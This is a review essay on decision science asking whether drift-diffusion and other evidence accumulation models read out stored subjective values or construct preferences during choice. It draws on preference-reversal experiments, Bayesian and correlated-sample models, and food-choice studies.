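# Whether evidence accumulation constructs preferences or reads out stored values

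## Two views of where preferences come from

Models of evidence accumulation describe how a person chooses between two options and how long the choice takes. Researchers in psychology, economics and neuroscience use these models widely but disagree about where the evidence comes from. The disagreement shows up when a person rates two snacks equally, hesitates between them, picks one, and later rates that one above the other. *Where do our preferences come from* (Voigt, 2022) reviews a growing number of studies that found this pattern, known as choice-induced preference change.

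On the readout view, the person already had a slightly different value for each snack, but the first ratings were too rough to show the difference. Hesitating gave the person time to average out the noise and find it, and the later ratings are a second reading of the same values. On the construction view, the person had no settled difference to find. They formed one while hesitating, perhaps by thinking about health or a craving for salt, and the later ratings reflect it. Both views predict a slow choice and a later gap in the ratings, so this case alone doesn't favour either.

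### A model borrowed from perception

Both views use the same two concepts. Subjective value is a number for how desirable an option is to one person, which puts a pear and an apple on the same scale. Evidence accumulation means adding up noisy samples for and against each option until the total reaches a threshold that triggers the choice.

Much of the modelling was first developed for perception. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, by Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, starts from a standard perceptual task. Dots move randomly on a screen while some proportion drift together to the left or right, and the observer has to say which. Each glimpse is weak evidence. In the drift-diffusion model (DDM), the standard model for two options, these glimpses add up in a running total, which rightward motion moves towards one bound and leftward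 motion towards the other. The person commits to an answer when the total reaches a bound. The drift rate is the average speed and direction at which the total moves, and it rises with the share of dots moving together. When that share is small, the total moves less steadily towards the correct bound, so answers are slower and more often wrong.

Researchers applied the model to snack choices by replacing motion strength with the difference between the snacks' subjective values. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour and colleagues (2019) had 30 people judge whether a display was more blue or more yellow, and also choose between snacks. People slowed down when the colours were nearly balanced and when the snacks were close in value. DDMs described choices and response times well in both tasks.

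In the dot task, however, the experimenter sets the true direction, so an observer who answers "left" to rightward dots has made a mistake. A snack's value has no such standard outside the person choosing. When someone picks the snack they rated lower, the researcher has only two conflicting responses from the same person. The choice may have been noisy, the rating may have been careless, or the value may have changed in between.

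Accumulating samples helps because errors cancel, but as Zylberberg and colleagues point out, only errors that the samples do not share can cancel. It is reasonable to assume independent errors when people judge dots, since noise in the visual signal is short-lived. Thoughts about food stay correlated for longer. A very hungry person weighs every item by how filling it is, and someone who sees French fries may notice a craving for salt that carries over into the next few choices. Further sampling will not average the craving away, and it is not obvious that it should, since the craving may be part of what the person wants just then. A drift-diffusion model that fits snack choices is therefore weaker evidence for stored values than it looks, because the fit supports accumulation to a bound but leaves open whether the values existed beforehand.

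### From utility theory to value-based models

The readout view comes from utility theory. Slovic's 1995 article *The Construction of Preference* traces the theory to Jeremy Bentham and James Mill and lists the assumptions of the first economic models: decision makers know their options and the consequences, notice any difference, however small, and can rank all the options to choose the one with the most utility. The ranking has to be complete, meaning any two options can be compared, and transitive, meaning someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

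Economists later dropped most of the psychology. Benhabib and Bisin explain the doctrine of revealed preference in *Choice and Process*: a theorem shows that a person whose choices obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising a value function, and only actual choices count as evidence for or against the theory. The function summarises the choices and adds no information. The economist Charles Plott wrote in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that economists had mostly taken no interest in what goes on inside people's heads.

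Strict revealed preference is thus compatible with stored values but doesn't require them. The readout view does require them, and evidence for them came from neuroscience. Researchers found neurons whose activity tracks subjective value, most notably in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes. The values of the as-if function began to look like quantities that the brain holds, and value-based DDMs could use the difference between two of them as the drift rate. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, a 2026 imaging study, still uses a model of this kind, in which one set of neurons represents the current information about the options and another adds it up over time.

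Voigt describes the traditional view as serial, with stable preferences coming first and choices following from them. On this view, only new outside information, such as how an item tastes, should change a preference. Some economists have arrived at the same models by a different route. Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, develops methods for recovering preferences from choices and response times together, and calls the DDM the most important model in that literature.

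### Preference reversals and the construction view

The construction view grew out of experiments with gambles. In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic observed that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while the prices they set on gambles depended mainly on the sums of money. If that was right, it should be possible to design two bets such that people choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, did so. One of their pairs looked like this:

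| Bet | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet (likely, modest win) | .99 chance of $4 | .01 chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet (unlikely, large win) | .33 chance of $16 | .67 chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the P bet, 127 of the students asked more for the $ bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

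Carelessness might produce some of these reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether it could account for them all. Their model assumes that a person truly prefers the P bet with probability *p* in both tasks, and misreports that preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed proportions then determine *p*(1 − *p*). The values from their three experiments were 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, but *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25. It reaches that maximum at *p* = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the responses.

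The students also did not seem indifferent, since they reported preferences just as strong on the pairs they reversed as on the others. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, one student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times but bid more for the riskier one. He bid 400 points each time for the safer bet, and 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier one. Another student said that his assessment of the riskier bet changed when he saw it alone because "it wasn't being compared with something".

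Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, replicated the finding with casino patrons in Las Vegas. In 1979, David Grether and Plott set out to discredit it as applied to economics. According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

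The most likely mechanism is that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The $ bet needs the larger adjustment, so it tends to be overpriced. Slovic reports that this overpricing accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals in one diagnostic study. When experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, so that prices and prizes were no longer both in dollars, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

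Slovic concluded from results like these that people's values often don't exist until they are asked for them. He compared such values to the calls of a baseball umpire in a joke, who says "they ain't nothing till I call them". He also drew on the work of John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, whose "adaptive decision maker" has no master list of preferences and builds an answer on the spot, for instance by ignoring what the options share or choosing by the most prominent attribute. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) collects the slogans of this school, which say that people invent preferences more than they find them and that the process is more like architecture than archaeology.

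Slovic's argument may not apply to snacks, because he was writing about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options such as careers, surgical treatments and gambles, and most people are familiar with snacks. Also, a reversal shows that the answer depends on how the question is asked, but this could happen either because people construct a separate value for each question or because two biased procedures read the same stored value.

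Evidence accumulation isn't specific to either view. In decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, a person imagines what each option might lead to. Each imagined outcome shifts a running "preference state", so the preference forms through accumulation. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* extends the model to choices made in several steps.

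### Positions in between

Plott answered the anomalies with the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but unfamiliar tasks bring out biases that hide them. With enough incentive and experience, people arrive at choices that reflect what they wanted all along. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott had already granted that direct tests can reject rational choice theory, and said that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott treated rational behaviour as needing no explanation and used psychology only to explain the exceptions, which is like a science of vision that studies only illusions.

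Experimental results are mixed. Sugden and his co-workers found that violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated practice for real stakes, and Loomes, Starmer and Sugden doubt that repeated markets generally reveal preferences free of anomalies. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, list several experiments in which choices converged towards rational benchmarks.

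A researcher who sees someone choose the same thing repeatedly cannot infer that the person has discovered a true preference. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) show in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* that if people must learn their tastes by trying things, they will never learn some of them, because trying something new means giving up something familiar. Their choices eventually stabilize, but may not match their true preferences.

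Another middle position is that people's tastes are stable but their knowledge of them is imprecise. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) describes Bayesian models of this sort. In these models, the estimates for both options start out equal and diverge as samples arrive, and the person recognises an existing preference more and more clearly.

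O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to preference reversals in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They assume that each person has one stable point of indifference between two options, plus random error that may be larger in choosing than in pricing. If the errors are symmetric, each person favors the same option more often than not in both tasks, but a population can still show a large gap between the tasks. For example, if people all prefer the $ bet, choose almost at random and price almost without error, they will choose the P bet nearly half the time but hardly ever price it higher. Under these weak assumptions, stable preferences rule out only gaps of more than 50 percentage points. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students chose the P bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 11.6% of the time, a gap of about 39 points.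 Even under the strictest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues tried, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments departed detectably from what stable preferences allow.

This weakens the classic argument but doesn't show that preferences are stable. Students reported strong preferences and repeated them, which is hard to explain if they were choosing almost at random. O'Donoghue and colleagues also rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 datasets in which the same people had both chosen between options and priced them, under the added assumption that tastes and errors follow normal distributions. People looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing in about half of the datasets and less cautious in the rest, whereas earlier researchers had expected them to look consistently more cautious when choosing.

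### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute conflates three questions: whether values exist before the choice, whether deliberation changes them, and whether the change lasts. Preference reversals mainly help establish whether there is a single value beforehand, and provide little evidence about what happens during a decision.

A person can already value an option and still revise that value while deliberating. Lee and Pezzulo give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange highly, mostly for taste. Taste doesn't settle the choice, so the person considers health, takes the orange, and later rates it higher because health now counts for more. The first ratings were real, but deliberation changed what the person based later ratings on. According to the older theory of cognitive dissonance, ratings can also change because people adjust their preferences after a hard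 decision, to ease the discomfort of having given something up. Such a change would be real but would not have influenced the choice.

Changes in preference may not last. Lee and Pezzulo cite evidence that ratings move furthest apart during deliberation and then come partly back together, and Voigt reports lasting change only for choices that people explicitly remembered. Someone might build a value for one decision and then lose it. That value would still be fully constructed, but a rating taken a week later might not show it.

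## The two views as models, and what each predicts

The readout view is easier to write as a model because it is the standard DDM plus two assumptions about its input values. The construction view covers several models that drop one or both assumptions. The two views share most of their mathematics, so researchers can fit the same data well and still disagree about what the fitted model represents.

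### The drift-diffusion model with values in it

Suppose a person is choosing between an apple and a pear, and let Δv be the difference between their subjective values (apple minus pear). The running total X starts at zero. Over each short interval dt it changes by

dX = kΔv dt + σ dW

Here kΔv is the drift rate, and k converts a difference in value into a speed. The term dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt, so σ sets the amount of noise. The person takes the apple if X reaches +B first and the pear if it reaches −B first.

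The assumption that drift is proportional to the strength of the evidence comes from the moving dots. *Using reaction times and binary responses to estimate psychophysical performance* summarises a model by Palmer and co-workers in which drift rises in proportion to the percentage of dots moving together. With values in place of dots, the chance of taking the apple is

P(apple) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2kΔvB/σ²))

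and the mean decision time is

(B / kΔv) × tanh(kΔvB/σ²)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. When Δv is zero, the mean decision time is B²/σ². A measured response time also includes the time needed to see the snacks and press the button, which modellers call non-decision time. Setting k, σ and B to 1, with time in seconds, gives these values:

| Δv | Chance of taking the apple | Mean decision time |
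|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 s |

Close choices are slow and unpredictable, as in the snack experiments. A more cautious person sets the bound further out. With B = 2 and Δv = 0.5, the chance of taking the apple rises from 73% to 88%, but the average decision now takes about 3 seconds.

Multiplying k, σ and B by the same number leaves both formulas unchanged, so choice and timing data cannot determine all three. Researchers therefore fix one of them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applies the formulas to differences in utility and sets the noise to 1. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* gives the formulas for any level of noise.

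Economists will recognize the first formula. Jordan notes that a DDM without its response times is the logit model, the usual statistical model of discrete choice. Choices alone therefore can't show that any accumulation took place, let alone what the person was accumulating. Researchers also can't measure Δv directly, so they have to estimate it from ratings or from the same choices the model is supposed to explain.

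### What the readout view adds

The equations do not specify what Δv is. On the readout view, each snack has a value before the person sees the pair, and that value stays the same during the choice and from one choice to the next. The samples are independent given those values, so the error in one sample does not help predict the error in the next. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the DDM this way, treating the drift as the underlying utility difference, which the person learns about from noisy signals. Lee and Pezzulo describe such inputs as stationary.

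A picture of an apple and a pear shows everything at once, unlike moving dots, which supply new evidence with every frame, so it is a bit odd that choosing between snacks should need samples. Shadlen and Shohamy (2016), in *Decision Making and Sequential Sampling from Memory*, ask why anyone would accumulate evidence if each easily recognised snack maps onto a value. They propose that the samples are memories, retrieved one after another. A defender of the readout view can instead treat the samples as repeated noisy readings of the same stored value.

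Those readings would have to be independent, which is hard for a brain to achieve. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, keep firing while an animal expects a reward. Shadlen and Shohamy consider these neurons unlikely to supply independent samples, because the noise in sustained firing stays correlated over long periods. Other neurons respond briefly to the value of an offer, but something would have to reactivate them for every new sample. The readout view could still be right, but it requires both a stored value and a way of taking fresh readings of it.

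### Why independence matters

Each of n samples of the difference between the apple and the pear has the true difference as its mean and a variance of σ², where σ is now the standard deviation of a single sample. If the samples are independent, the variance of their average is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Now let every pair of samples correlate at ρ. The variance of the sum consists of n variances, which add up to nσ², and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

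σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

More sampling shrinks only the part that contains n. The rest, ρσ², stays however long the person deliberates. Suppose that σ = 1, that the apple is truly better by 0.2, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. A person who picks whichever snack has the higher average will then pick the apple this often:

| Number of samples | Independent samples (ρ = 0) | Correlated samples (ρ = 0.1) |
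|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 25 | 84% | 71% |
| 100 | 98% | 73% |
| No limit | 100% | 74% |

If samples have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of them is only as informative as ten independent ones. Going from 25 samples to 100 raises accuracy by 14 percentage points when samples are independent, but by about 2 when they are correlated. In the DDM, the person stops at a bound, so the number of samples varies from choice to choice, but correlation limits the benefit of extra deliberation in the same way.

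Each sample can be split into three parts: the true difference, an error unique to that sample, and an error shared by all samples in the decision. In this example the shared error has a standard deviation of about 0.32, which is larger than the true difference of 0.2. A person who samples for long enough will learn the sum of the true difference and the shared error very accurately, and in 26% of decisions that sum favours the pear.

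The two views interpret this sum differently. On the readout view, the common part is an error that the person failed to remove, and choosing the pear was a mistake. On the construction view, the sum is the value at that moment, cravings included, and the "true" difference of 0.2 is only an average over many states of mind. Because the algebra is the same on both views, data can help decide between them only by showing how the common part behaves, for instance whether it lasts into the next choice or shows up in a later rating.

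The ceiling is strict only if the common part lasts for the whole decision. Hunger easily outlasts a decision of a few seconds, but a passing thought about salt might not. If the correlation fades, so that neighbouring samples correlate at 0.9, samples two apart at 0.81, and so on, averaging can still reach any precision. But the person needs nearly twenty times as many samples as they would if the samples were independent.

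### Four kinds of construction model

In construction models, the values themselves can change over time. The drift at each moment depends on what the apple and the pear are worth to the person at that moment, rather than on a constant Δv. There are several ways to model this change, some closer to the readout view than others.

In a correlated-samples model, each snack has a long-run average value, and its momentary value fluctuates slowly around that average. The correlated-evidence DDM of Zylberberg and colleagues is one example. This kind of model departs least from the readout view, because one could reasonably say that the person stores the average. But the choice reflects the momentary value, and the person can't directly access the average while choosing.

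**Changing attributes or weights.** Here a value is a weighted sum of attributes, and the weights shift as the person deliberates. Lee and Pezzulo's example of choosing between a chocolate bar and an orange shows that a small shift can reverse the preference. Suppose the chocolate scores 9 for taste and 2 for health, and the orange scores 8 and 9. If taste has a weight of 0.9 and health 0.1, the chocolate is ahead by 8.3 to 8.1. If the weights move to 0.7 and 0.3, the orange is ahead by 8.3 to 6.9. The taste and health scores stay the same, so they could all be stored even though the overall values are new. Lee and Pezzulo's multi-attribute DDM lets each attribute influence the choice differently. There is also evidence that people start processing the more important attributes earlier, and another version of the model lets evidence on one attribute start accumulating before evidence on the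 others.

**Feedback from the emerging choice.** In these models, an option that is ahead gains further because it is ahead. The simplest equation adds one term to the DDM:

dX = (kΔv + λX) dt + σ dW

This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* (Zhang, 2012) traces it to Busemeyer and Townsend, who originated decision field theory. If λ is positive, the running total accelerates in the direction it has already taken, and early evidence counts most. If λ is negative, the total leaks and late evidence counts most. At λ = 0 the model is the ordinary DDM.

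The extra term counts as construction only if it changes the values themselves, so that a person leaning towards the apple starts to find apples tastier. Lee and Pezzulo cite research on such "coherence shifts" and a recent proposal in which noise is treated as true evidence. A chance run of samples favouring the apple would then raise the drift towards it and so create a preference. A single choice and its response time can't show whether the feedback affects the values or only the running total.

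**Comparison without any overall value.** A person might compare two snacks one attribute at a time, moving the running total towards whichever is better on that attribute. The total would reach a bound without the person computing what either snack is worth overall. Suppose that, from best to worst, the snacks rank apple, pear, plum on taste; pear, plum, apple on health; and plum, apple, pear on convenience. If all three attributes count equally, the person will tend to choose the apple over the pear, the pear over the plum, and the plum over the apple, a cycle that no set of fixed values can produce.

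Whether the model departs from the readout view depends on what the person adds up. If they add the size of each advantage, with constant weights, the total equals the difference between two weighted sums, and the model becomes a DDM with overall values again. Only rules that distort the sizes, such as counting how many attributes favor each option, make different predictions.

The drift can change during a choice while the underlying values stay fixed, so a changing drift does not by itself imply construction. In the attentional DDM, which Krajbich and co-workers introduced in 2010, for example, the drift changes whenever the person looks from one snack to the other, because the snack they aren't looking at counts for less. *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* adds attention to a model in which people take noisy samples of each item's underlying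 value.

### A fixed value that the person has to estimate

In a hybrid model, deliberation provides evidence about a value that never changes. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, describe a diner choosing between two lunch menus. Each menu has a true reward, which is how much the diner would enjoy it. The diner doesn't know the true rewards but knows roughly how good menus tend to be, which is their prior belief. Thinking about a menu produces noisy evidence about its true reward.

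Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence. Suppose the prior has a mean of m and a variance of s², and the evidence has a variance of σ² for one second of sampling. After t seconds, the diner's best estimate of the reward is

(m/s² + x/σ²) / (1/s² + t/σ²)

where x is the total of the evidence so far, and the variance of the estimate is 1/(1/s² + t/σ²). For example, let both variances be 1, let the average menu be worth 5, and let the evidence for this one average 7. The estimate is 5 at the start, 6 after one second and 6.5 after three, while its variance falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The diner's opinion of the menu has clearly changed, but the menu's true reward has not.

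Tajima and colleagues then work out when the diner should stop thinking and choose. Each second of thought carries a penalty, such as the risk of missing the waiter again. At every moment, the diner compares the expected reward of choosing now with the expected reward of thinking a little longer and then choosing, minus the penalty. In the basic version of the problem, raising both menus' estimated rewards by the same amount raises both sides equally, so only the difference between the estimates matters. The best policy is then a DDM whose drift is the difference between the true rewards.

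Its bounds have to move closer together over time. Early on, each bit of evidence makes the estimates much more certain, so waiting is worthwhile. Later evidence adds little, and a diner who still can't tell which menu is better should pick one. Someone who faces many such choices in a limited time should also let the bounds close faster when the options are good on average, because deliberation delays the next good meal.

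This derivation explains why a person with fixed values should deliberate in this way, which the readout view otherwise leaves unexplained. But the DDM stops being optimal if enjoyment does not rise in proportion to reward, or if the two menus' rewards and noise are correlated in certain ways. Tajima and colleagues also assume, without testing, that true rewards are fixed. They count thinking about a menu's features one after another as a source of noise in the evidence, whereas a construction theorist would say that this process makes the value.

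Polania (2019) applies a similar idea to ratings. If people infer values with limited capacity to represent them, their ratings and choices will both vary even when their tastes stay the same. The model accounts for this variability and for people's confidence in their ratings. It also implies that a rating and a later choice will sometimes disagree, because they rely on two imperfect estimates of the same value.

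Lee and Pezzulo object that if both estimates start equal, they can only move apart during deliberation, and the person has no initial preference to abandon. In experiments, however, ratings are often closer together after a choice than before it, and people fairly often choose the snack they had rated lower and then rate it higher. The model could instead give each option its own prior, which would move the starting point of the running total. Lee and Pezzulo reply that the first and last estimates would then differ only in precision, and that any spreading of alternatives (growth in the rating gap between the chosen and the rejected snack) would be pure noise.

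That reply seems too strong. A Bayesian estimate stays close to the prior mean while evidence is scarce and moves towards the true value as evidence arrives, as with the menu that went from 5 to 6.5. So if the two snacks have the same prior but different true values, the expected gap between their estimates grows with deliberation. If the person uses the improved estimates in the second round of ratings, those ratings will spread apart systematically even though the values are fixed. The hybrid therefore predicts some of what researchers usually count as evidence for construction.

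### Why a good fit does not decide

Researchers usually test a value-based DDM by grouping choices by the difference in ratings and plotting two curves, one for how often people choose each option and one for how long they take. The readout model often fits both curves well, and so do its rivals, because of a feature that modellers added to the DDM long before the debate about value-based choice began.

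The basic DDM predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long on average if the starting point is midway between the bounds. But in difficult tasks, wrong answers are usually slower. In 1978 the psychologist Roger Ratcliff accounted for this by letting the drift rate vary randomly from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with standard deviation η. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) explain in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability in the Diffusion Decision Model?* that people in memory experiments remember some words better than others, and the random variation stood in for these real differences between items.

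It produces slow errors because most errors come from trials with a small momentary difference, which take longer. Suppose that a person's ratings always put the apple ahead by the same amount, but that the momentary difference is 2 on half of the trials and 0.5 on the other half. With the settings used earlier, the person takes the pear on 2% of the trials with a difference of 2, which last 0.48 seconds on average, and on 27% of those with a difference of 0.5, which last 0.92 seconds. Choices of the pear therefore average 0.90 seconds and choices of the apple 0.67, even though the two take equally long when the momentary difference is the same.

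A researcher who knows only the ratings can't tell the two halves apart. They will fit a single average drift with some variability around it and describe the choices of the pear as errors. The model will fit the data reasonably well, even though the person's values were changing throughout.

This variability is mathematically identical to the common part of the correlated samples. An error that lasts for a whole decision shifts the drift by a constant amount, which differs from one decision to the next. If the error has a standard deviation of s, the drift varies across decisions with a standard deviation of η = ks. The accuracy ceiling is also the same. A person with a true difference of 0.2 and a common part of 0.32 cannot exceed 74% accuracy, however far out the bounds are. A construction theorist and a readout theorist can therefore write down the same model, with the first interpreting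 η as fluctuation in value and the second as noise.

Simulations confirm that the estimate of drift variability can include changes in drift that the model leaves out. *Pupil-linked phasic arousal predicts a reduction of choice bias across species* reports a simulation in which the drift was biased by different amounts in two conditions. A model that allowed the bias to differ recovered the correct drift variability, while one that forced the bias to be the same overestimated it, and did so more as the difference between the conditions grew. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, likewise found that random variation in drift could explain why people's slower answers are less accurate, but that deterministic biases could have the same effect.

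Collapsing bounds and strong competition between separate totals for each option can produce slow errors, just as a large η can, so a large η is not evidence that values are changing. For instance, Zylberberg and colleagues used collapsing bounds in their DDM with fixed values to explain why people are usually faster when they choose the snack they rated higher. Both that model and their model with correlated evidence captured the choice and response-time curves.

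Sun and colleagues tested the placeholder idea with 132 people who each completed 20 sessions of a word-recognition task. They had measures of several likely sources of variation in drift: how common each word was, how long ago the person had studied it, whether they had already recalled it, and brain activity recorded from the scalp. In data simulated from such sources alone, η for the studied words fell nearly to zero once the model included them. In the real data, the same sources accounted for a large amount of variation in drift, yet η did not fall much. They concluded that something other than varying drift was producing the slow errors. The task involved memory rather than preference, but in preference tasks too, η can reflect mechanisms that have nothing to do with the quality of the evidence.

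Jones and Dzhafarov showed that if the parameters may follow any distribution, the model can fit virtually any data and becomes unfalsifiable. Defenders answer that hardly anyone uses such unrestricted distributions. Even so, quite different models often make similar predictions. Zhang notes that the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model and a DDM with variable drift predict the same levelling-off of accuracy when people get more time. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues, in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, warn that the predictions of accumulation models with fundamentally different components can be so similar that fits to behaviour rarely show which is right.

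The curves are the main obstacle to settling the dispute about values, because they depend only on how the drift is distributed at each difference in ratings. Shuffling the order of the trials in an experiment would leave the curves unchanged but remove any trace of one choice influencing the next. A craving that lasts for twenty trials can therefore give the same curves as a fresh random error on each trial.

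One remedy is to keep the trials in order and track the parameters through the session. *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (2022) replaces random variability in the DDM with parameters that evolve from trial to trial. Voss (2024), in *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models*, tested such models on a perceptual task in which the experimenters changed the difficulty and the emphasis on speed or accuracy. The estimated parameters closely followed the changes, and models that allowed both gradual and abrupt shifts fitted best. To detect a change in preference, researchers also have to check whether the apple gained or lost value relative to other snacks, because boredom can lower a drift rate too.

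### Where the predictions differ

The readout view's sharpest prediction is about repeated pairs. If a person takes the apple with probability p each time, independently, the chance that two choices between the same snacks agree is p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.73 that is about 61%, whether the choices are 2 trials apart or 200. If values drift, agreement should fall as the gap grows. Slow changes in attention could produce a milder version of the same pattern, since they make p rise and fall. A related test is whether the order of the choices adds any information, which it should not if values are fixed and samples are independent.

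In both tests, the Bayesian hybrid's predictions depend largely on whether the person keeps the estimates from earlier choices. If they start afresh each time, the hybrid predicts the same results as the readout model. If they keep their estimates, agreement between repeated choices will decline as the gap between them grows, because new evidence about the snacks arrives in between, but their choices should also become more consistent as the session goes on. Wandering values alone give no reason to expect that improvement.

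Later ratings of the two options don't separate the models very well, because nearly all of the models predict some spreading of alternatives. Ratings of snacks that weren't part of the choice are more informative. If the orange won because health gained weight, the rating of a pear that wasn't offered should rise too. Feedback from the choice should mainly change the ratings of the two options in it.

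Memory damage is a weak test of the readout view because the view doesn't specify where the brain stores values. Choices should be normal if values are stored outside the damaged area, but noisier and slower if reading them requires that area. Models that build values from remembered experiences are compatible with fewer outcomes.

If each option has a fixed value of its own, adding a third option should not change the relative preference between the first two. However, in *Optimal policy for multi-alternative decisions*, Tajima, Drugowitsch and colleagues derive the best policy for choices among several options and find that a simple neural circuit can carry it out using normalization, which scales each option's signal by the signals for the others. Some influence of a third option might therefore come from how the brain compares fixed values.

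The table gives the predictions of the simplest version of each model.

| Model | Repeated pairs | Trial order | Later ratings | Memory damage | Added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Agreement does not depend on the gap | Irrelevant | Spreading only from noise in the ratings | No effect, or noisier choices if reading a value needs the damaged area | Relative preference unchanged, apart from effects of the comparison process |
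| Bayesian hybrid | As for readout, unless estimates carry over; then agreement falls with the gap but improves over the session | Matters only if estimates carry over | Gap grows as estimates sharpen | Slower, less consistent choices if the evidence comes from memory | As for readout |
| Correlated samples | Agreement falls as the gap grows | Matters; recent choices are the best guide | Shift towards the choice, then fade | Slower, less consistent choices if samples are memories | No effect unless the new option changes the state of mind |
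| Changing attributes or weights | Agreement is higher while the new weights last | Matters, including for other items with the same attribute | Rise for everything strong on the attribute that gained weight | Fewer attributes considered | Preference can shift if the new option draws attention to an attribute |
| Feedback from the choice | Earlier choice tends to repeat if the change lasts | Matters for items already chosen or rejected | Chosen item rises and rejected item falls, mostly after close choices | Lasting changes weaken if they depend on remembering the choice | No specific prediction |
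| No overall value | No effect of the gap by itself | Irrelevant by itself | Need not match the choices | Depends on whether the person remembers the attributes | Preferences can reverse or run in a circle |

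## What supports stored and stable values

The readout view assumes that values exist before a choice and persist after it. If so, people's ratings from one day should predict their choices on another, and they should give much the same answers when asked again. Their brains should also carry a signal of a snack's value that doesn't depend on the other options.

### Predicting choices from old ratings

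DDMs of snack choice, including the attentional DDM of Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, usually take the drift from ratings that people gave shortly before choosing. Predicting choices from ratings made on another day is a harder test. Barakchian, Raja Beharelle and Hare (2021), in *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, had 23 young adults come to the laboratory hungry five times in two weeks. In the first session they rated 180 foods for taste and for healthiness. In every session they made about 210 choices between two foods, knowing they would have to eat one of the foods they picked. About half of the trials had a cue to choose naturally, and the others had a cue to consider health.

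On the natural trials of the first session, people chose the food they had rated tastier 72% of the time. The same ratings predicted choices about as well in the later sessions, with no significant change. These are out-of-sample predictions because the rule "take the tastier food" has no parameters to fit. People also chose faster when the foods differed more in taste, and this held across the sessions, as a DDM with fixed values predicts.

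The taste ratings themselves were less steady. For the 60 foods that people rated in all five sessions, the intraclass correlation was 0.58. This means that roughly 58% of the variation in a person's ratings came from lasting differences between foods, and the rest came from changes between sessions.

If that 42% were real change in taste that lasted a whole session, the ratings should predict same-day choices much better than choices on other days. Assuming normal distributions, ratings that correctly predict 72% of same-day choices would predict only about 62% of later ones. Barakchian and colleagues found no such drop. With 23 people, they could have missed a small drop, but probably not one of ten percentage points. Most of the 42% was therefore either noise in the ratings or shifts in taste too brief to last from the rating task to the choices.

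This is good evidence against tastes that change from day to day, but it doesn't rule out cravings that come and go within a session, because those would make the ratings equally poor guides on every day.

The cue to consider health had a much larger effect than the passing of two weeks. On health trials, people chose the tastier food only 57% of the time from the same set of foods. In a DDM fitted to the first session, the weights on taste and health were 0.89 and −0.13 on natural trials, and 0.32 and 0.90 on health trials. A construction theorist can argue that the cue led people to form new overall values from their existing opinions about taste and health. But the instructions also asked people to pick the healthier food as often as they could, so part of the change came from following instructions, and it is unclear how much their own preferences changed.

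### What to measure first

Whether 72% is a good score depends on how consistently people choose when given the same pairs again. This consistency limits how well any model with fixed values can predict their choices, so a researcher should measure it before fitting any model.

Suppose that values are fixed and that a person takes the apple over the pear with probability p on each occasion, independently. The best possible forecast is whichever snack the person takes more often. It will be right with probability ½ + d, where d is the distance of p from ½. The chance that two choices agree, p² + (1 − p)², then equals ½ + 2d². Let A be the rate of agreement averaged over all pairs. The best possible hit rate then lies somewhere between A and

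½ + √((A − ½)/2)

It is at the lower end if every pair is either a certainty or a coin toss, and at the upper end if all pairs are equally hard.

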